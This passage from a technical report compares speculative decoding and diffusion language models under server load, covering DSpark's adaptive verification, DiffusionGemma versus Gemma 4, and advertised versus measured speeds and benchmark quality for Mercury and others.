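of the experts. With 8 of 128 experts per token, as in Gemma 4, that is 6% for one token, 23% for four and 98% for 64. Checking a three-token draft for one user therefore means reading 3.6 times as many expert weights as a plain pass does. For 64 users, a plain pass already reads almost all of them, so the drafts add little reading and most of the arithmetic capacity is still idle. In theory, speculation suits such a model best at medium batch sizes. (As with DiffusionGemma's blocks, some sharing of experts probably reduces the penalty for a single user.)

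When Kong and colleagues added this effect, their model fitted three mixture-of-experts models much better, especially at light load. But in Meta's measurements, Llama 4 Maverick's speedup shrank as the batch grew, even though the model uses only 17 billion of its roughly 400 billion weights per token and so should saturate only at a very large batch size. Tang and colleagues don't explain why, but sparsity alone evidently doesn't preserve the speedup.

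### DSpark: checking fewer tokens as load rises

If a server could predict exactly how many drafted tokens the main model would accept, it could check only those. Liu and colleagues simulated this for Llama 3.1 8B. For one user editing code, with tokens drafted by text lookup, the speedup would rise from 2.1x to 2.75x, and the benefit of perfect prediction generally grew with the batch size. A real server can't predict the number exactly, but it can estimate the probabilities of acceptance.

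Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DSpark*, built a system around such estimates at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. The drafter starts from DFlash, whose one-pass drafts can contain clashes such as "Buenos Kong", and adds a small correction. For position k, the DFlash part gives every token v a score Uₖ(v), and a lookup table adds a bonus B(u, v) that depends on the token u just before it:

probability of v ∝ exp(Uₖ(v) + B(u, v)).

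After "Buenos", the table raises the score for "Aires" and lowers the score for "Kong". The server has to apply this correction one position at a time, but each step is so small that, with 128 requests, the correction added at most 1.3% to the length of a round.

In chat tests with the 4-billion-weight Qwen3 as the main model, it accepted DFlash's first token 72% of the time, against 53% for EAGLE-3, whose drafter has fewer layers. When the model had accepted the first six tokens of a seven-token block, it accepted the last one 63% of the time for DFlash and 74% for EAGLE-3. DSpark's acceptance rate starts as high as DFlash's and avoids most of the decline. On one set of chat questions, DSpark yielded 3.64 tokens per round, DFlash 3.07 and EAGLE-3 2.39, with all three trained on the same data.

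A second small component estimates the probability that the main model will accept each drafted token if it has accepted the ones before. Multiplying these estimates gives each token's chance of surviving. The raw estimates were too optimistic, by 3–8 percentage points on average, so Cheng and colleagues calibrated them on separate data, which cut the error to about 1 point. When the server starts, it also measures how many passes per second it can run with different numbers of tokens. It then decides what to check as follows:

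1. It ranks the drafted tokens of all users by their chance of surviving.
2. It adds them to the pass in that order, and after each one recalculates the expected output per second, which is the expected number of finished tokens times the passes per second.
3. It stops when adding another token would lower the expected output.

If the idealised server has 100 users writing code at a 90% acceptance rate and 100 chatting at 50%, plain generation produces 200 tokens per unit of time. Checking three drafted tokens per user produces 531 tokens per pass, but the pass takes 2.67 times as long, so the rate is still about 200. The scheduler instead uses the 100 free places for the coders' first drafted tokens, which are the most likely to be accepted. That raises the rate to 290 tokens per unit of time, a gain of 45%. Another token would have at most an 81% chance of being accepted and would slow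 the pass for everyone. The coders get all of the gain, and the people chatting get the same speed as before. With only 20 users, the scheduler would check every drafted token.

Choosing which draft tokens to check could break the lossless guarantee. If the server saw a token before deciding whether to check it, some tokens would become more likely than under the main model. The algorithm avoids this by stopping at the first drop in output. In production, DeepSeek sets the number of tokens to check using estimates made two steps earlier, which can't depend on the current draft.

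### Results under live traffic

DeepSeek deployed DSpark with drafts of up to five tokens on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It measured DSpark's published gains against *MTP-1*, multi-token prediction that drafts one token, rather than against plain generation. DeepSeek had drafted only one token at a time because fixed drafts of three or five tokens lowered total throughput when many people used the service.

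At the same total throughput as MTP-1, DSpark raised per-user speed by 60–85% on Flash and 57–78% on Pro. When the service had to guarantee each user a minimum speed, DSpark raised total throughput by 51% on Flash (at 80 tokens per second) and 52% on Pro (at 35 tokens per second). Cheng and colleagues also report a 661% rise on Flash at 120 tokens per second, but they caution against reading it as a typical speedup because MTP-1 could serve hardly anyone at that speed.

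These results come from curves fitted to live traffic, so the two drafters may not have handled the same mix of requests. They also don't include a run without speculation. If MTP-1 was about 1.5 times as fast as plain generation, which is only a guess, DSpark would be roughly 2.4 to 2.8 times as fast as plain generation.

DeepSeek's typical load was below 200 simultaneous requests for Flash and below 150 for Pro. At these loads, the scheduler checked about four to six tokens per request, including the one that every pass needs, compared with two for MTP-1. It checked fewer as the load rose. Cheng and colleagues report that batches usually stay well below the saturation point because cache space and the number of waiting requests limit them first.

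In *Adaptive Verification in vLLM* (2026), vLLM's developers served DeepSeek-V4-Pro on eight B300 chips with between 1 and 256 simultaneous requests. The main model accepted the first of seven drafted tokens more than 70% of the time, but the last less than 10% of the time. With a scheduler that cut tokens unlikely to be accepted when the server was busy, speculation still beat generation without it at 256 requests, although the developers don't state by how much. The same setting also worked well at low load, so operators no longer have to pick a draft length.

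LMSYS's *DSpark in SGLang* reports a similar result for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on H200 chips. DSpark was faster than both plain generation and MTP at every batch size up to 256, even when MTP used the better of two draft lengths at each size. The test repeated a single prompt of school maths questions, which are easy to predict, so ordinary traffic would probably gain less. Shortening the drafts made no difference for one user and helped mainly at large batches.

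The team also mixed three kinds of request. The scheduler checked an average of 5.2 tokens per step for school maths, 3.8 for difficult chat questions and 2.9 for poetry. Users still received 88–97% of the tokens they would have received if the scheduler had checked every draft in full.

An operator can also turn speculation off when the server is busy. Wen and colleagues built a switch that avoids most of the overhead they had found in vLLM and SGLang. For agents running on a 14-billion-weight model on A100s, the switch cut the average time per task to 64.6 seconds, from 82.5 seconds with no speculation. When they also gave priority to the tasks closest to completion, the average fell to 44.5 seconds, partly because finishing those tasks early shrank the batch and let the server use speculation more often.

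### How much of the gain survives

At around 100 users, the better results for dense models with short, fixed drafts are speedups of 1.2 to 2 times, roughly half the usual 2 to 4 times. Uno's speedup of 1.5 to 1.6 times at full batches is in the same range. Long fixed drafts and poorly suited drafters can eliminate the speedup at 30 to 60 users, but an operator can respond by shortening the drafts or turning drafting off.

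DeepSeek's results suggest that a large sparse model with a good drafter and an adaptive scheduler can keep at least a 2x speedup under the load of a major commercial service. This is the most relevant evidence for frontier labs, though it depends on an estimate of how much MTP-1 contributed. Providers that sell a fast mode run smaller batches, so the customers who care most about speed would keep most of the speedup a single user would get.

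## How diffusion models fare when many users share a server

Diffusion and speculative decoding both rely on idle arithmetic capacity, so both lose their advantage as more users share a server. *K-Forcing* (2026) lists both as methods that struggle to raise throughput under heavy load. Diffusion loses its advantage sooner because it needs much more arithmetic for each finished token.

### Thirteen positions for each finished token

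Each DiffusionGemma pass processes 256 token positions and yields 19.74 finished tokens on average, or about 13 positions per finished token. Speculative decoding with three drafted tokens and a 70% acceptance rate processes four positions for every 2.53 tokens, or about 1.6 per token. Plain generation processes one position per token. These ratios, inferred from published figures, ignore attention and memory traffic, so they matter only once arithmetic limits the server.

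The table applies them to the idealised dense model from the previous section, which saturates at 300 positions per pass. The figures show how many finished tokens the whole server produces per unit of time.

| Users | Plain generation | Three drafted tokens | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 19.7 |
| 9 | 9 | 23 | 23 |
| 23 | 23 | 58 | 23 |
| 75 | 75 | 190 | 23 |
| 300 | 300 | 190 | 23 |

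With one user, diffusion produces nearly eight times as much output as speculative decoding. Two users exceed the capacity of a forward pass, so diffusion's total output barely rises as more join. Speculative decoding catches up at about nine users and plain generation at 23. At 300 users, plain generation produces 13 times as much output as diffusion.

With speculative decoding, an operator can shorten drafts when the server gets busy, but DiffusionGemma processes its full block at every step. vLLM's *DiffusionGemma* describes how the model runs through vLLM's existing code for speculative decoding. The software treats the block as 256 drafted tokens and rejects them all after each denoising step until the block is finished, then accepts them all.

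### The crossover near 32 users

The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* also compares the model with Gemma 4 at larger batch sizes, using the same chip and text lengths as in its single-user test. Gemma 4 used MTP with four drafted tokens. DiffusionGemma had higher per-user speed and total throughput up to about 32 simultaneous requests. Beyond that, Gemma 4 had higher total throughput and therefore, with the same number of users, also served each user faster.

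Gemma 4's drafter was weak. If it yielded 1.4 tokens per pass here, as in the team's single-user comparison, Gemma 4 processed about 3.6 positions per finished token. With a better drafter, Gemma 4 would probably have caught up with DiffusionGemma at fewer than 32 users.

However, DiffusionGemma was running at less than a third of its theoretical maximum when the two models were level at 32 users. Each position takes about 7.6 billion operations, so at the H100's peak rate DiffusionGemma could finish some 20,000 tokens per second in total. With 32 users, Gemma 4 has to read nearly all of its 25 GB of weights in every pass, which takes about 7.5 milliseconds. At 1.4 tokens per user per pass, that limits Gemma 4 to roughly 6,000 tokens per second, and DiffusionGemma was only as fast as Gemma 4.

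Sampling may explain much of the shortfall. If sampling time, 3.06 milliseconds per step for one user, grows in proportion to the number of users, it alone limits total throughput to about 6,450 tokens per second (19.74 tokens per step ÷ 0.00306 seconds per step). The team hasn't tuned sampling for more than one user and calls its current GPU routines suboptimal for larger batches. It expects a significant gain from considering only the most likely tokens at each position instead of all 262,000.

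Tuning could therefore move the crossover well above 32 users. But even if DiffusionGemma reached its arithmetic limit, Gemma 4 would catch up at about 110 users with this drafter, or about 60 with one that yields 2.53 tokens per pass. (Both estimates ignore the time spent reading caches.)

Google doesn't recommend DiffusionGemma for busy servers. In the release announcement, *DiffusionGemma*, O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) write that diffusion offers "diminishing returns and can result in higher serving costs" in cloud services with heavy traffic. They say the speedup is for local use and small numbers of simultaneous requests. The sample command in vLLM's deployment guide, *diffusiongemma-26B-A4B-it*, limits the server to four requests at a time.

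NVIDIA, by contrast, tells enterprise developers that the model's speed lowers serving costs and allows higher concurrency. But the H100 speed it quotes, up to 1,000 tokens per second, is about what vLLM measured with a single user, so it doesn't support a claim about busy servers.

### Two studies from October 2025

Earlier open diffusion models lost their speed advantage with even fewer users. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared three models of 7 to 8 billion weights on an A800, a variant of the A100, in *How Efficient Are Diffusion Language Models?* Llama 3.1 8B is autoregressive, and the other two are diffusion models. LLaDA 8B reprocesses the prompt and the whole answer at every step, while Fast-dLLM v2 works block by block and can reuse its cache. Each model generated 256-token answers to school maths problems, in batches of 1 to 64.

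By default, both diffusion models finished about one token per step, and Llama was the fastest of the three. LLaDA's total throughput stayed flat as the batch grew, because a single request already made it compute-bound. Letting Fast-dLLM v2 accept every token above a confidence threshold made it up to three times as fast for one user. With this setting, it was faster than Llama in batches of up to four with 40-token prompts, but only up to two with 920-token prompts. The tests used a general research library instead of dedicated serving software, so the exact batch sizes at which Llama overtakes Fast-dLLM v2 may differ on commercial servers.

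In *Hardware Characterization of Diffusion vs. Autoregressive Language Model Inference*, Fan and Skadron found the same flat throughput on an H100. Going from one request at a time to 16 raised total throughput by only 8% for LLaDA and 16% for Dream, which also processes the full sequence at every step, so each request took about 14 times as long.

In the other October 2025 study, Kim and colleagues ran LLaDA with 32-token blocks and an approximate cache, and compared it with Llama 3 8B on an A100. With 128-token prompts and answers, Llama's throughput scaled well until the batch size reached about 16. LLaDA's plateaued much lower, at a batch size of about eight. Longer prompts reduced the benefit of batching for both models and made LLaDA run out of memory at smaller batch sizes.

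They also tested LLaDA with fewer denoising steps. Its peak throughput rose almost in proportion, but its accuracy collapsed. The second column below is calculated from the block size and the number of steps.

| Steps per 128-token answer | Positions per finished token | School maths (GSM8K) | Short programs (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 32 | 73.6% | 35.4% |
| 64 | 16 | 70.6% | 32.3% |
| 32 | 8 | 61.7% | 17.7% |
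| 16 | 4 | 29.7% | 9.1% |
| 4 | 1 | 6.1% | 3.7% |

At four steps, LLaDA does about as much arithmetic per token as plain generation, but it gets almost every maths problem wrong. On the same problems, DiffusionGemma processes about 11 positions per finished token and scores 96%. DiffusionGemma is newer and stronger in other ways too, but it was trained to generate text in fewer steps, which addresses LLaDA's inaccuracy at low step counts.

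### Adjusting the block to the load

Diffusion servers can also waste less arithmetic when busy. In *Optimus*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a scheduler for this and tested it on an A100 with SDAR, a diffusion model converted from Qwen3 8B. With fixed 32-token blocks, SDAR finished 3.8 tokens per pass, or one for every 8.4 positions computed. The A100 saturated at about 16 users, and the original Qwen3 8B had higher throughput beyond 128 users.

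Optimus stores finished tokens in the cache as soon as possible, so the model doesn't have to process them again at every step. It then processes only a chunk of the block, between 2 and 32 positions long. Before each step, the scheduler picks the chunk size c that maximises

(expected finished tokens per user at size c × number of users) ÷ expected time for the pass.

The system uses pass times measured in advance and estimates the number of finished tokens from recent steps. At 0.5 requests per second, it almost always used the full chunk of 32 positions. At 4.9 requests per second, the batch averaged 25 requests, and the chunk averaged about 21 positions and sometimes dropped to six. Accuracy changed little on the benchmarks tested.

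For one user, SDAR with Optimus was 5.6 times as fast as plain generation with Qwen3. At 256 users, SDAR with Optimus had more than twice the throughput of SDAR with fixed blocks, and Qwen3 led it by only 9.3%. A better scheduler can't close that gap entirely, because SDAR predicts each token from a blank and then has to process the finished token again to store it in the cache, so it processes at least two positions per token.

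Wei and colleagues argue that servers rarely handle 256 requests at once, which fits DeepSeek's typical loads of below 200. They also simulated chat requests arriving at random and required at most 50 milliseconds per token for 90% of requests. Under that limit, Optimus could handle almost twice as many requests per second as plain generation with Qwen3.

The SDAR comparison is the best evidence that diffusion can help on a moderately busy server, but it didn't include speculative decoding. At around 100 users, speculative decoding with short drafts still makes dense models 1.2 to 2 times as fast, which could close much of the speed gap without SDAR's loss of accuracy.

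Better scheduling also helps, because requests in a batch finish their blocks at different times. Fan and Skadron warn that a server may have to leave a finished request's place empty until the current block ends. The version of SGLang that Wei and colleagues tested had this problem because it waited for every request to finish its block before changing the batch. At 256 users, Optimus had 8.5 times SGLang's throughput. vLLM already avoids the wait by mixing requests at different stages in one pass.

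*FlowBlock* (2026) also lets blocks progress at different rates and reports 1,471 tokens per second for 32 users on short programs, 2.95 times the previous figure. This compares two ways of running diffusion models, so it doesn't show that they are faster than autoregressive models.

### Cache reads, newer chips and Mercury

The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* points out that diffusion gets many more tokens from each read of a user's KV cache, which is the strongest theoretical argument for using it on busy servers. This advantage should matter most for agents, whose sessions build up long contexts.

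The calculation below tests the argument on Llama 3.1 8B with 16-bit weights on an H100. It assumes that a diffusion version would also finish 19.74 tokens per 256-position pass, and that speculative decoding yields 2.53 tokens for every three drafted. The results are theoretical limits on total tokens per second and account for the arithmetic for attention.

| Context per user | Users | Plain generation | Speculative decoding | Diffusion |
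|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 tokens | 48 | 2,400 | 6,000 | 3,700 |
| 65,536 tokens | 7 | 310 | 780 | 1,500 |

At 8,192 tokens of context, diffusion beats plain generation but not speculative decoding. At 65,536 tokens it beats both, because the chip's memory has room for only seven users. With so few users, plain generation leaves most of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle, and reading their caches takes up most of each pass.

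A drafter that yielded five tokens per pass would eliminate this lead. The lead also depends on the assumption that diffusion runs at the chip's peak rate, and it would shrink for models with smaller caches, such as DiffusionGemma, which limits attention in some layers to a window of nearby tokens. The team hasn't tested the argument and leaves measurements under realistic traffic to future work.

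The team also expects newer chips to favour diffusion because their ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth is growing. For the idealised dense model, Rubin's saturation point of 456 tokens would raise diffusion's maximum from about 23 to 35 tokens per unit of time. But the server could also check three-token drafts for 114 users, instead of about 75, before arithmetic becomes the limit. Diffusion would still need about eight times as many positions per finished token as speculative decoding.

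Diffusion's speed advantage can also shrink on hardware with less arithmetic capacity relative to its memory bandwidth. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag caution that DiffusionGemma may not show the same speedup on Apple's Mac chips for this reason.

Inception says its commercial models cope well with load. In *Introducing Mercury 2*, Ermon writes that the company optimises for "p95 latency under high concurrency", the response time that 95% of requests stay within when many arrive together. He also mentions stable throughput on busy systems, but gives no measurements of either, and neither does Inception's Mercury 3 announcement. Inception may well have solved problems that open models still have, but outsiders can't tell from these announcements.

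### Where diffusion still has an opening

Speculative decoding gains less speed on a full server, but that doesn't make diffusion a better choice there. When checking drafts is no longer worthwhile, the operator can return to plain generation, which processes one position per token. Diffusion would need much more arithmetic, and the server has no arithmetic capacity to spare. Long contexts may be an exception, because they can fill a server's memory while much of its arithmetic capacity is still idle.

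Diffusion models can compete on servers that keep batches small to give each user more speed. At $2 per hour for an H100, DiffusionGemma's tokens cost about 38 cents per million with one user, compared with $1.83 for Gemma 4 with MTP. By the calculation above, Gemma 4 with this drafter can give each of 32 users at most about 190 tokens per second. An operator who promises more than that has to run smaller batches, and in that range DiffusionGemma was faster and cheaper.

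An operator could also run DiffusionGemma in diffusion mode when the server is quiet and in autoregressive mode when it is busy, because the model can still write one token at a time. Its autoregressive scores mostly fall between those of its diffusion mode and those of the original Gemma 4. But the two modes have different output distributions, so the quality of an answer would depend on how many other people were using the server. Turning a lossless drafter on and off doesn't change the output distribution.

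## Whether the advertised speeds hold on equal hardware and at equal quality

Developers advertise 1,000 to 1,500 tokens per second for most well-known diffusion models. Measuring how much of that speed comes from diffusion requires running a diffusion model and an autoregressive model on the same chips, with the same number of users, and checking that their answers are equally good. The advertised comparisons with commercial models don't meet these conditions. Google's test of DiffusionGemma against Gemma 4 comes much closer, but it used a weak drafter, and the two models differ in quality.

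### Advertised and measured speeds

Outside measurements have mostly been lower than the advertised figures. Google advertised 1,479 tokens per second for Gemini Diffusion, an experimental model it previewed in May 2025. The software developer Simon Willison measured 857 in the preview. In June 2026 he timed DiffusionGemma on NVIDIA's free hosted service, which returned 2,409 tokens in 4.4 seconds, or 547 per second. That time includes connection time and any wait in a queue, so the model itself ran faster.

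Inception's models have had more outside testing. Artificial Analysis, which tests models through their public interfaces, lists Mercury 2 at 794 tokens per second and Mercury 2.5 at 746 on its *Inception* page. A version of the page from late September 2026 listed them at 455 and 728.

| Model | Advertised tokens per second | Hardware named | Measured by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Diffusion (May 2025) | 1,479 | – | 857 (Willison) |
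| Mercury Coder Mini (2025) | 1,109 | H100 | – |
| Mercury 2 (February 2026) | 1,009 | NVIDIA Blackwell | 600 (Google), 455 to 987 (Artificial Analysis) |
| DiffusionGemma (June 2026) | about 1,500 | one H100 | at least 547 (Willison) |
| Mercury 2.5 (September 2026) | 1,107 | "widely-available NVIDIA GPUs" | 728 to 746 (Artificial Analysis) |
| Mercury 3 (October 2026) | 1,068 | "NVIDIA GPUs" | none at launch |

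The figure of 600 for Mercury 2 comes from the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*. In July 2026 the team sent benchmark questions to the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to model providers. OpenRouter reports only the total time for each request, so the team fitted

total time = α × prompt tokens + β × output tokens + γ

separately for each benchmark. The constant γ covers fixed delays such as the network, and 1/β is the generation speed. Over seven benchmarks this gave an average of 600 tokens per second at high reasoning effort and 547 at medium effort. On hard science questions it was only 453. A few answers got stuck in a loop and ran to the 50,000-token limit at very high speed, so the averages are slightly too favourable to Mercury.

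The same report cites a median of about 987 from Artificial Analysis in July, and atoms.dev quotes a reading of 1,196. Mercury 2 has therefore sometimes reached its advertised speed and sometimes run at less than half of it. Inception may have updated the model between readings, but changes in load and hardware probably explain much of the variation.

Inception says Mercury 3 is "just as fast" as Mercury 1, but that also depends on which of the two original Mercury models it means. Mercury 3 matches the speed of the smaller one. The larger one, Mercury Coder Small, ran at 737 tokens per second on an H100, according to atoms.dev.

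### Why "5–10 times faster than Haiku" doesn't compare methods

Microsoft's Azure catalogue page for the model, *Mercury-2*, advertises inference 5–10 times faster than two small commercial models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 Mini. This roughly matches the speeds customers get. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 9B vs Claude 4.5 Haiku* lists Haiku at 96 tokens per second, so Mercury 2 was 4.7 to 10 times as fast at the speeds in the table.

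Inception claims that Mercury 3 is four to eight times faster than GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, the small models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell now. That implies that the two rivals run at about 130 to 270 tokens per second, which is plausible, since Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs GPT-5.6 Luna* lists Luna's predecessor at 126. But Constantin notes that all the launch figures come from Inception itself.

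Even if these ratios are accurate, they compare services rather than methods. OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose the size of these models, the chips they run on, how many users share a server or whether a drafter is in use, and each of these can change the speed a great deal. In the earlier example of a 13-billion-weight autoregressive model on eight TPUs, the limit was 240 tokens per second for one user and 59 for each of 64 users. A good drafter makes generation 2 to 4 times as fast for a single user. An operator who served one user at a time with a drafter, instead of 64 without one, could therefore make the same model on the same chips roughly 8 to 16 times as fast for that user.

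By the same measure, the autoregressive model Ling-3.0-flash runs at 1,120 tokens per second, nearly 12 times as fast as Claude 4.5 Haiku. On real school maths problems it runs at 511 tokens per second, which is still more than five times as fast.

Judging by Inception's prices, several users probably share each Mercury 3 server. At the regular price of $0.70 per million output tokens, one user receiving 1,068 tokens per second pays about $2.70 per hour for output. That would cover little more than one H100 at $2 per hour, and the launch price, which is half as high, wouldn't cover even one. Input fees could make up the difference, though, or Inception could be selling at a loss. If users do share servers, Mercury 3 keeps its speed with more than one user, which would favour diffusion.

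A lead in tokens per second also doesn't shorten waits proportionally. Mercury 2 reasons before it answers, and Artificial Analysis' *Mercury 2* reports 3.64 seconds until the first token of the answer. The median for models at similar prices is 9.20 seconds, about 2.5 times as long. Octen, an Inception customer that runs searches for smart glasses, reports a median generation time of 0.9 seconds with Mercury 3 and a median total time of 2.2 seconds, so its users would wait more than a second even if generation were instant.

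### DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 on one H100

DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 have the same architecture and nearly the same number of weights. Google ran both on one H100 with 8-bit weights, serving one user. DiffusionGemma averaged 1,456 tokens per second, 4.8 times as many as Gemma 4 with multi-token prediction (MTP).

The main weakness is the drafter, which made Gemma 4 only 1.49 times as fast. The team lists the drafter at 1.40 tokens per forward pass, well below the 3 to 6 it attributes to the best methods.

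The 1.49-fold speedup reported for Gemma 4 with MTP is higher than 1.40 tokens per pass should allow. A pass that checks a draft takes at least as long as a plain one, so the speedup can't exceed 1.40. The team measured MTP on SPEED-Bench, a benchmark for speculative decoding, and may have timed plain generation on different text. Or 1.40 may count only the accepted draft tokens, in which case each pass yielded 2.40 tokens in total. Each round of drafting and checking would then have taken about 1.6 times as long as a plain pass, which is plausible for a mixture-of-experts model. Either way, the speedup is well below the usual 2 to 4 times.

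The difference in text also affects the comparison. DiffusionGemma's average comes mostly from maths and code, where it does best, and MTP would probably also have done better on such predictable text.

When Google released the Gemma 4 drafters, it advertised speedups of up to 3 times for the model family. Its demonstration of the 26-billion-weight model, from which DiffusionGemma was made, showed "half the wait time" on an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation chip. Google also said that this model has "unique routing challenges" with a single request on Apple's chips, where it needs four to eight simultaneous requests to reach a speedup of about 2.2 times. Google saw similar gains from larger batches on the A100. This fits the earlier calculation that, for a single user, each drafted token makes the chip read additional experts. Gemma 4 26B is therefore a difficult case for speculative decoding,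 and its drafter is also weak.

The table shows how DiffusionGemma's lead would change if a drafter gave Gemma 4 a larger speedup on the same H100.

| Gemma 4's drafter | Speedup over plain generation | Tokens per second | DiffusionGemma's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 204 | 7.1 times |
| MTP, as the team measured it | 1.5 | 303 | 4.8 times |
| MTP, at the speedup in Google's demonstration | 2 | 408 | 3.6 times |
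| Google's best case for the Gemma 4 family | 3 | 612 | 2.4 times |
| Top of the usual range | 4 | 816 | 1.8 times |

The lower rows are plausible but unproven for Gemma 4. On the much larger Qwen 3.5, also a mixture-of-experts model, DFlash was 1.5 times as fast as MTP. If DFlash beat MTP by the same factor on Gemma 4, Gemma 4 would reach about 455 tokens per second and DiffusionGemma would be 3.2 times as fast. With a good drafter for Gemma 4, a lead of 2 to 3.5 times therefore seems a fair estimate for maths and code. For short answers to instructions, DiffusionGemma runs at only 732 tokens per second, so a drafter that doubled Gemma 4's speed would cut the lead to 1.8 times.

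DiffusionGemma could get faster too. Eliminating the time it spends on sampling, for example, would make it 1.3 times as fast.

### What DiffusionGemma loses in quality

DiffusionGemma scored lower than Gemma 4 on all 20 benchmarks the team ran. The table gives results with reasoning on, including Mercury 2's at high effort.

| | DiffusionGemma, diffusion mode | DiffusionGemma, autoregressive mode | Gemma 4 | Mercury 2 |
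|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2026) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 | 91.7 |
| Hard science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 | 75.2 |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 | 79.4 |
| Varied reasoning puzzles (BigBench EH) | 47.6 | 59.1 | 64.8 | 48.9 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 96.3 | 96.6 | 96.7 | 96.5 |
| Customer service for a shop (Tau2 Retail) | 71.5 | 75.4 | 85.5 | – |
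| Average of seven benchmarks | 80.8 | 86.3 | 89.3 | 86.4 |

(The last row averages the seven benchmarks that the team also used for its speed figures. They include the first three in the table, three more on programming and one on maths in several languages.)

DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 score almost the same on school maths, so someone who only needs a model for easy tasks loses little accuracy by choosing DiffusionGemma. On competition maths, DiffusionGemma gets 31% of the problems wrong, compared with 12% for Gemma 4.

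In DiffusionGemma's autoregressive mode, the retrained weights generate one token at a time, as Gemma 4 does, and average 86.3. Retraining therefore accounts for about 3 points of the 8.5-point gap, and generating by diffusion accounts for the other 5.5. The split varies by task, with diffusion accounting for 15 of the 19 points lost on competition maths but only 2 of the 8 lost on LiveCodeBench.

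But the 5.5-point difference reflects more than the switch to diffusion. Answers are 30% longer in autoregressive mode, and longer reasoning usually raises scores. The team also trained the diffusion mode to finish in few steps, which sacrificed some quality. Users can't recover that quality by running more steps, because scores hardly improve beyond 48 steps.

The team's other explanations concern the conversion. The team started from autoregressive weights instead of training a diffusion model from scratch, could run only a fairly short first training stage, and kept an architecture and data mix that suit Gemma 4. In tasks with images, the model also sometimes fails to mark the end of its reasoning, which lowered its score on one benchmark to 54.3 in reasoning mode, compared with 66.0 in plain mode. Isolating diffusion's effect on quality would require training both kinds of model from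 scratch with the same data and amount of compute.

### Mercury's quality

Mercury 2 beats Gemma 4 on competition maths and programming, so diffusion doesn't by itself rule out good results on these tasks. Mercury 2 trails by 7 points on science questions and 16 on the reasoning puzzles. Inception hasn't disclosed Mercury 2's size, so doing this well may have required a model much larger than Gemma 4.

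Google also used two private benchmarks, which can't have leaked into Mercury's training data. Mercury 2 scored 82.7 in maths, against 87.2 for Gemma 4, and 79.1 in programming, against 96.3. The programming gap may be partly due to Mercury's endless loops, which the team noticed particularly on that benchmark. On the other six benchmarks, Mercury 2 averages 87.6 and Gemma 4 averages 88.2.

Inception says in its announcement that Mercury 3 outperforms GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Its chief executive, Stefano Ermon, made a weaker claim to Hiner, calling the model "comparable" to them. The announcement also quotes a customer, TinyFish, which reported that Mercury 3 completed half of 50 live web-navigation tasks, significantly more than OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. With 50 tasks, the margin of error on Mercury 3's completion rate is about 14 percentage points either way.

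Inception's previous claim of this kind doesn't hold up well. In September, Ermon announced a "40% increase in intelligence" from Mercury 2 to Mercury 2.5 and called the new model comparable to Claude Haiku 4.5. On Artificial Analysis's general index, which combines many benchmarks, Mercury 2.5 scored 12 and Mercury 2 scored 11 in late September. The other version of the Artificial Analysis page has Mercury 2 ahead, 14 to 12. Haiku 4.5 scores 17, though possibly on a different version of the index.

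### Waiting time at similar quality

Users wait for a whole answer, so its length matters as much as the generation speed. DiffusionGemma's answers are shorter than Gemma 4's, so its advantage looks even larger in waiting time than in speed. The waiting times below are the average number of tokens per answer divided by the average speed, and the scores are averages of the same seven benchmarks.

| Model and mode | Average score | Tokens per answer | Tokens per second | Waiting time |
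|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 with MTP, reasoning | 89.3 | 7,207 | 303 | 24 s |
| Mercury 2, high effort | 86.4 | 3,882 | 600 | 6.5 s |
| Gemma 4 with MTP, no reasoning | 83.9 | 1,816 | 303 | 6.0 s |
| Mercury 2, medium effort | 81.4 | 1,222 | 547 | 2.2 s |
| DiffusionGemma, reasoning | 80.8 | 4,001 | 1,479 | 2.7 s |
| DiffusionGemma, no reasoning | 72.6 | 829 | 1,512 | 0.5 s |

When both models reason, Gemma 4 takes almost nine times as long to finish as DiffusionGemma, but its answers are clearly better. Gemma 4 is a better match with its reasoning mode off. It presumably still works through problems in its answers, since it writes 1,816 tokens on average. It scores higher on 17 of the 20 benchmarks than DiffusionGemma does with reasoning, although several of the margins are below one point.

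The wait for an answer from this version of Gemma 4 is only 2.2 times as long as from DiffusionGemma. If a better drafter doubled Gemma 4's plain speed, its wait would fall to 4.5 seconds, or 1.6 times DiffusionGemma's. If the drafter tripled that plain speed, the wait would be 3.0 seconds, only slightly longer than DiffusionGemma's. These figures are rough because the speeds and answer lengths come from different text, but they suggest that much of DiffusionGemma's speed advantage over Gemma 4 disappears when the two are compared at equal quality.

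DiffusionGemma can give a usable answer in half a second, which Gemma 4 can't. It could also use its speed to improve quality. In the 24 seconds that Gemma 4 needs for one answer with reasoning, DiffusionGemma could write about nine and pick the most common result. The report's benchmark results don't show how much this would help.

### Accuracy under parallelism

Comparing models at a single setting can mislead, because a developer can usually make a diffusion model faster by accepting worse answers. *d3LLM* (2026) proposes a measure that covers the whole range of settings. It plots accuracy against parallelism, for instance the number of tokens finished per pass, and takes a weighted area under the curve:

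accuracy under parallelism = area under W(y) × y,

where y is the accuracy and W(y) is a weight that shrinks as y falls below the best accuracy anyone achieves on that task. More parallelism at full accuracy raises the result a lot, and more parallelism at low accuracy barely raises it.

The earlier results for LLaDA on school maths show why the weight is necessary. Accuracy fell from 73.6% to 6.1% as the model went from one token per step to 32. More than half of the unweighted area lies between 8 and 32 tokens per step, where most answers are wrong. With an example weight of e^(−3 × (1 − y ÷ best accuracy)), that range makes up only a fifth of the area.

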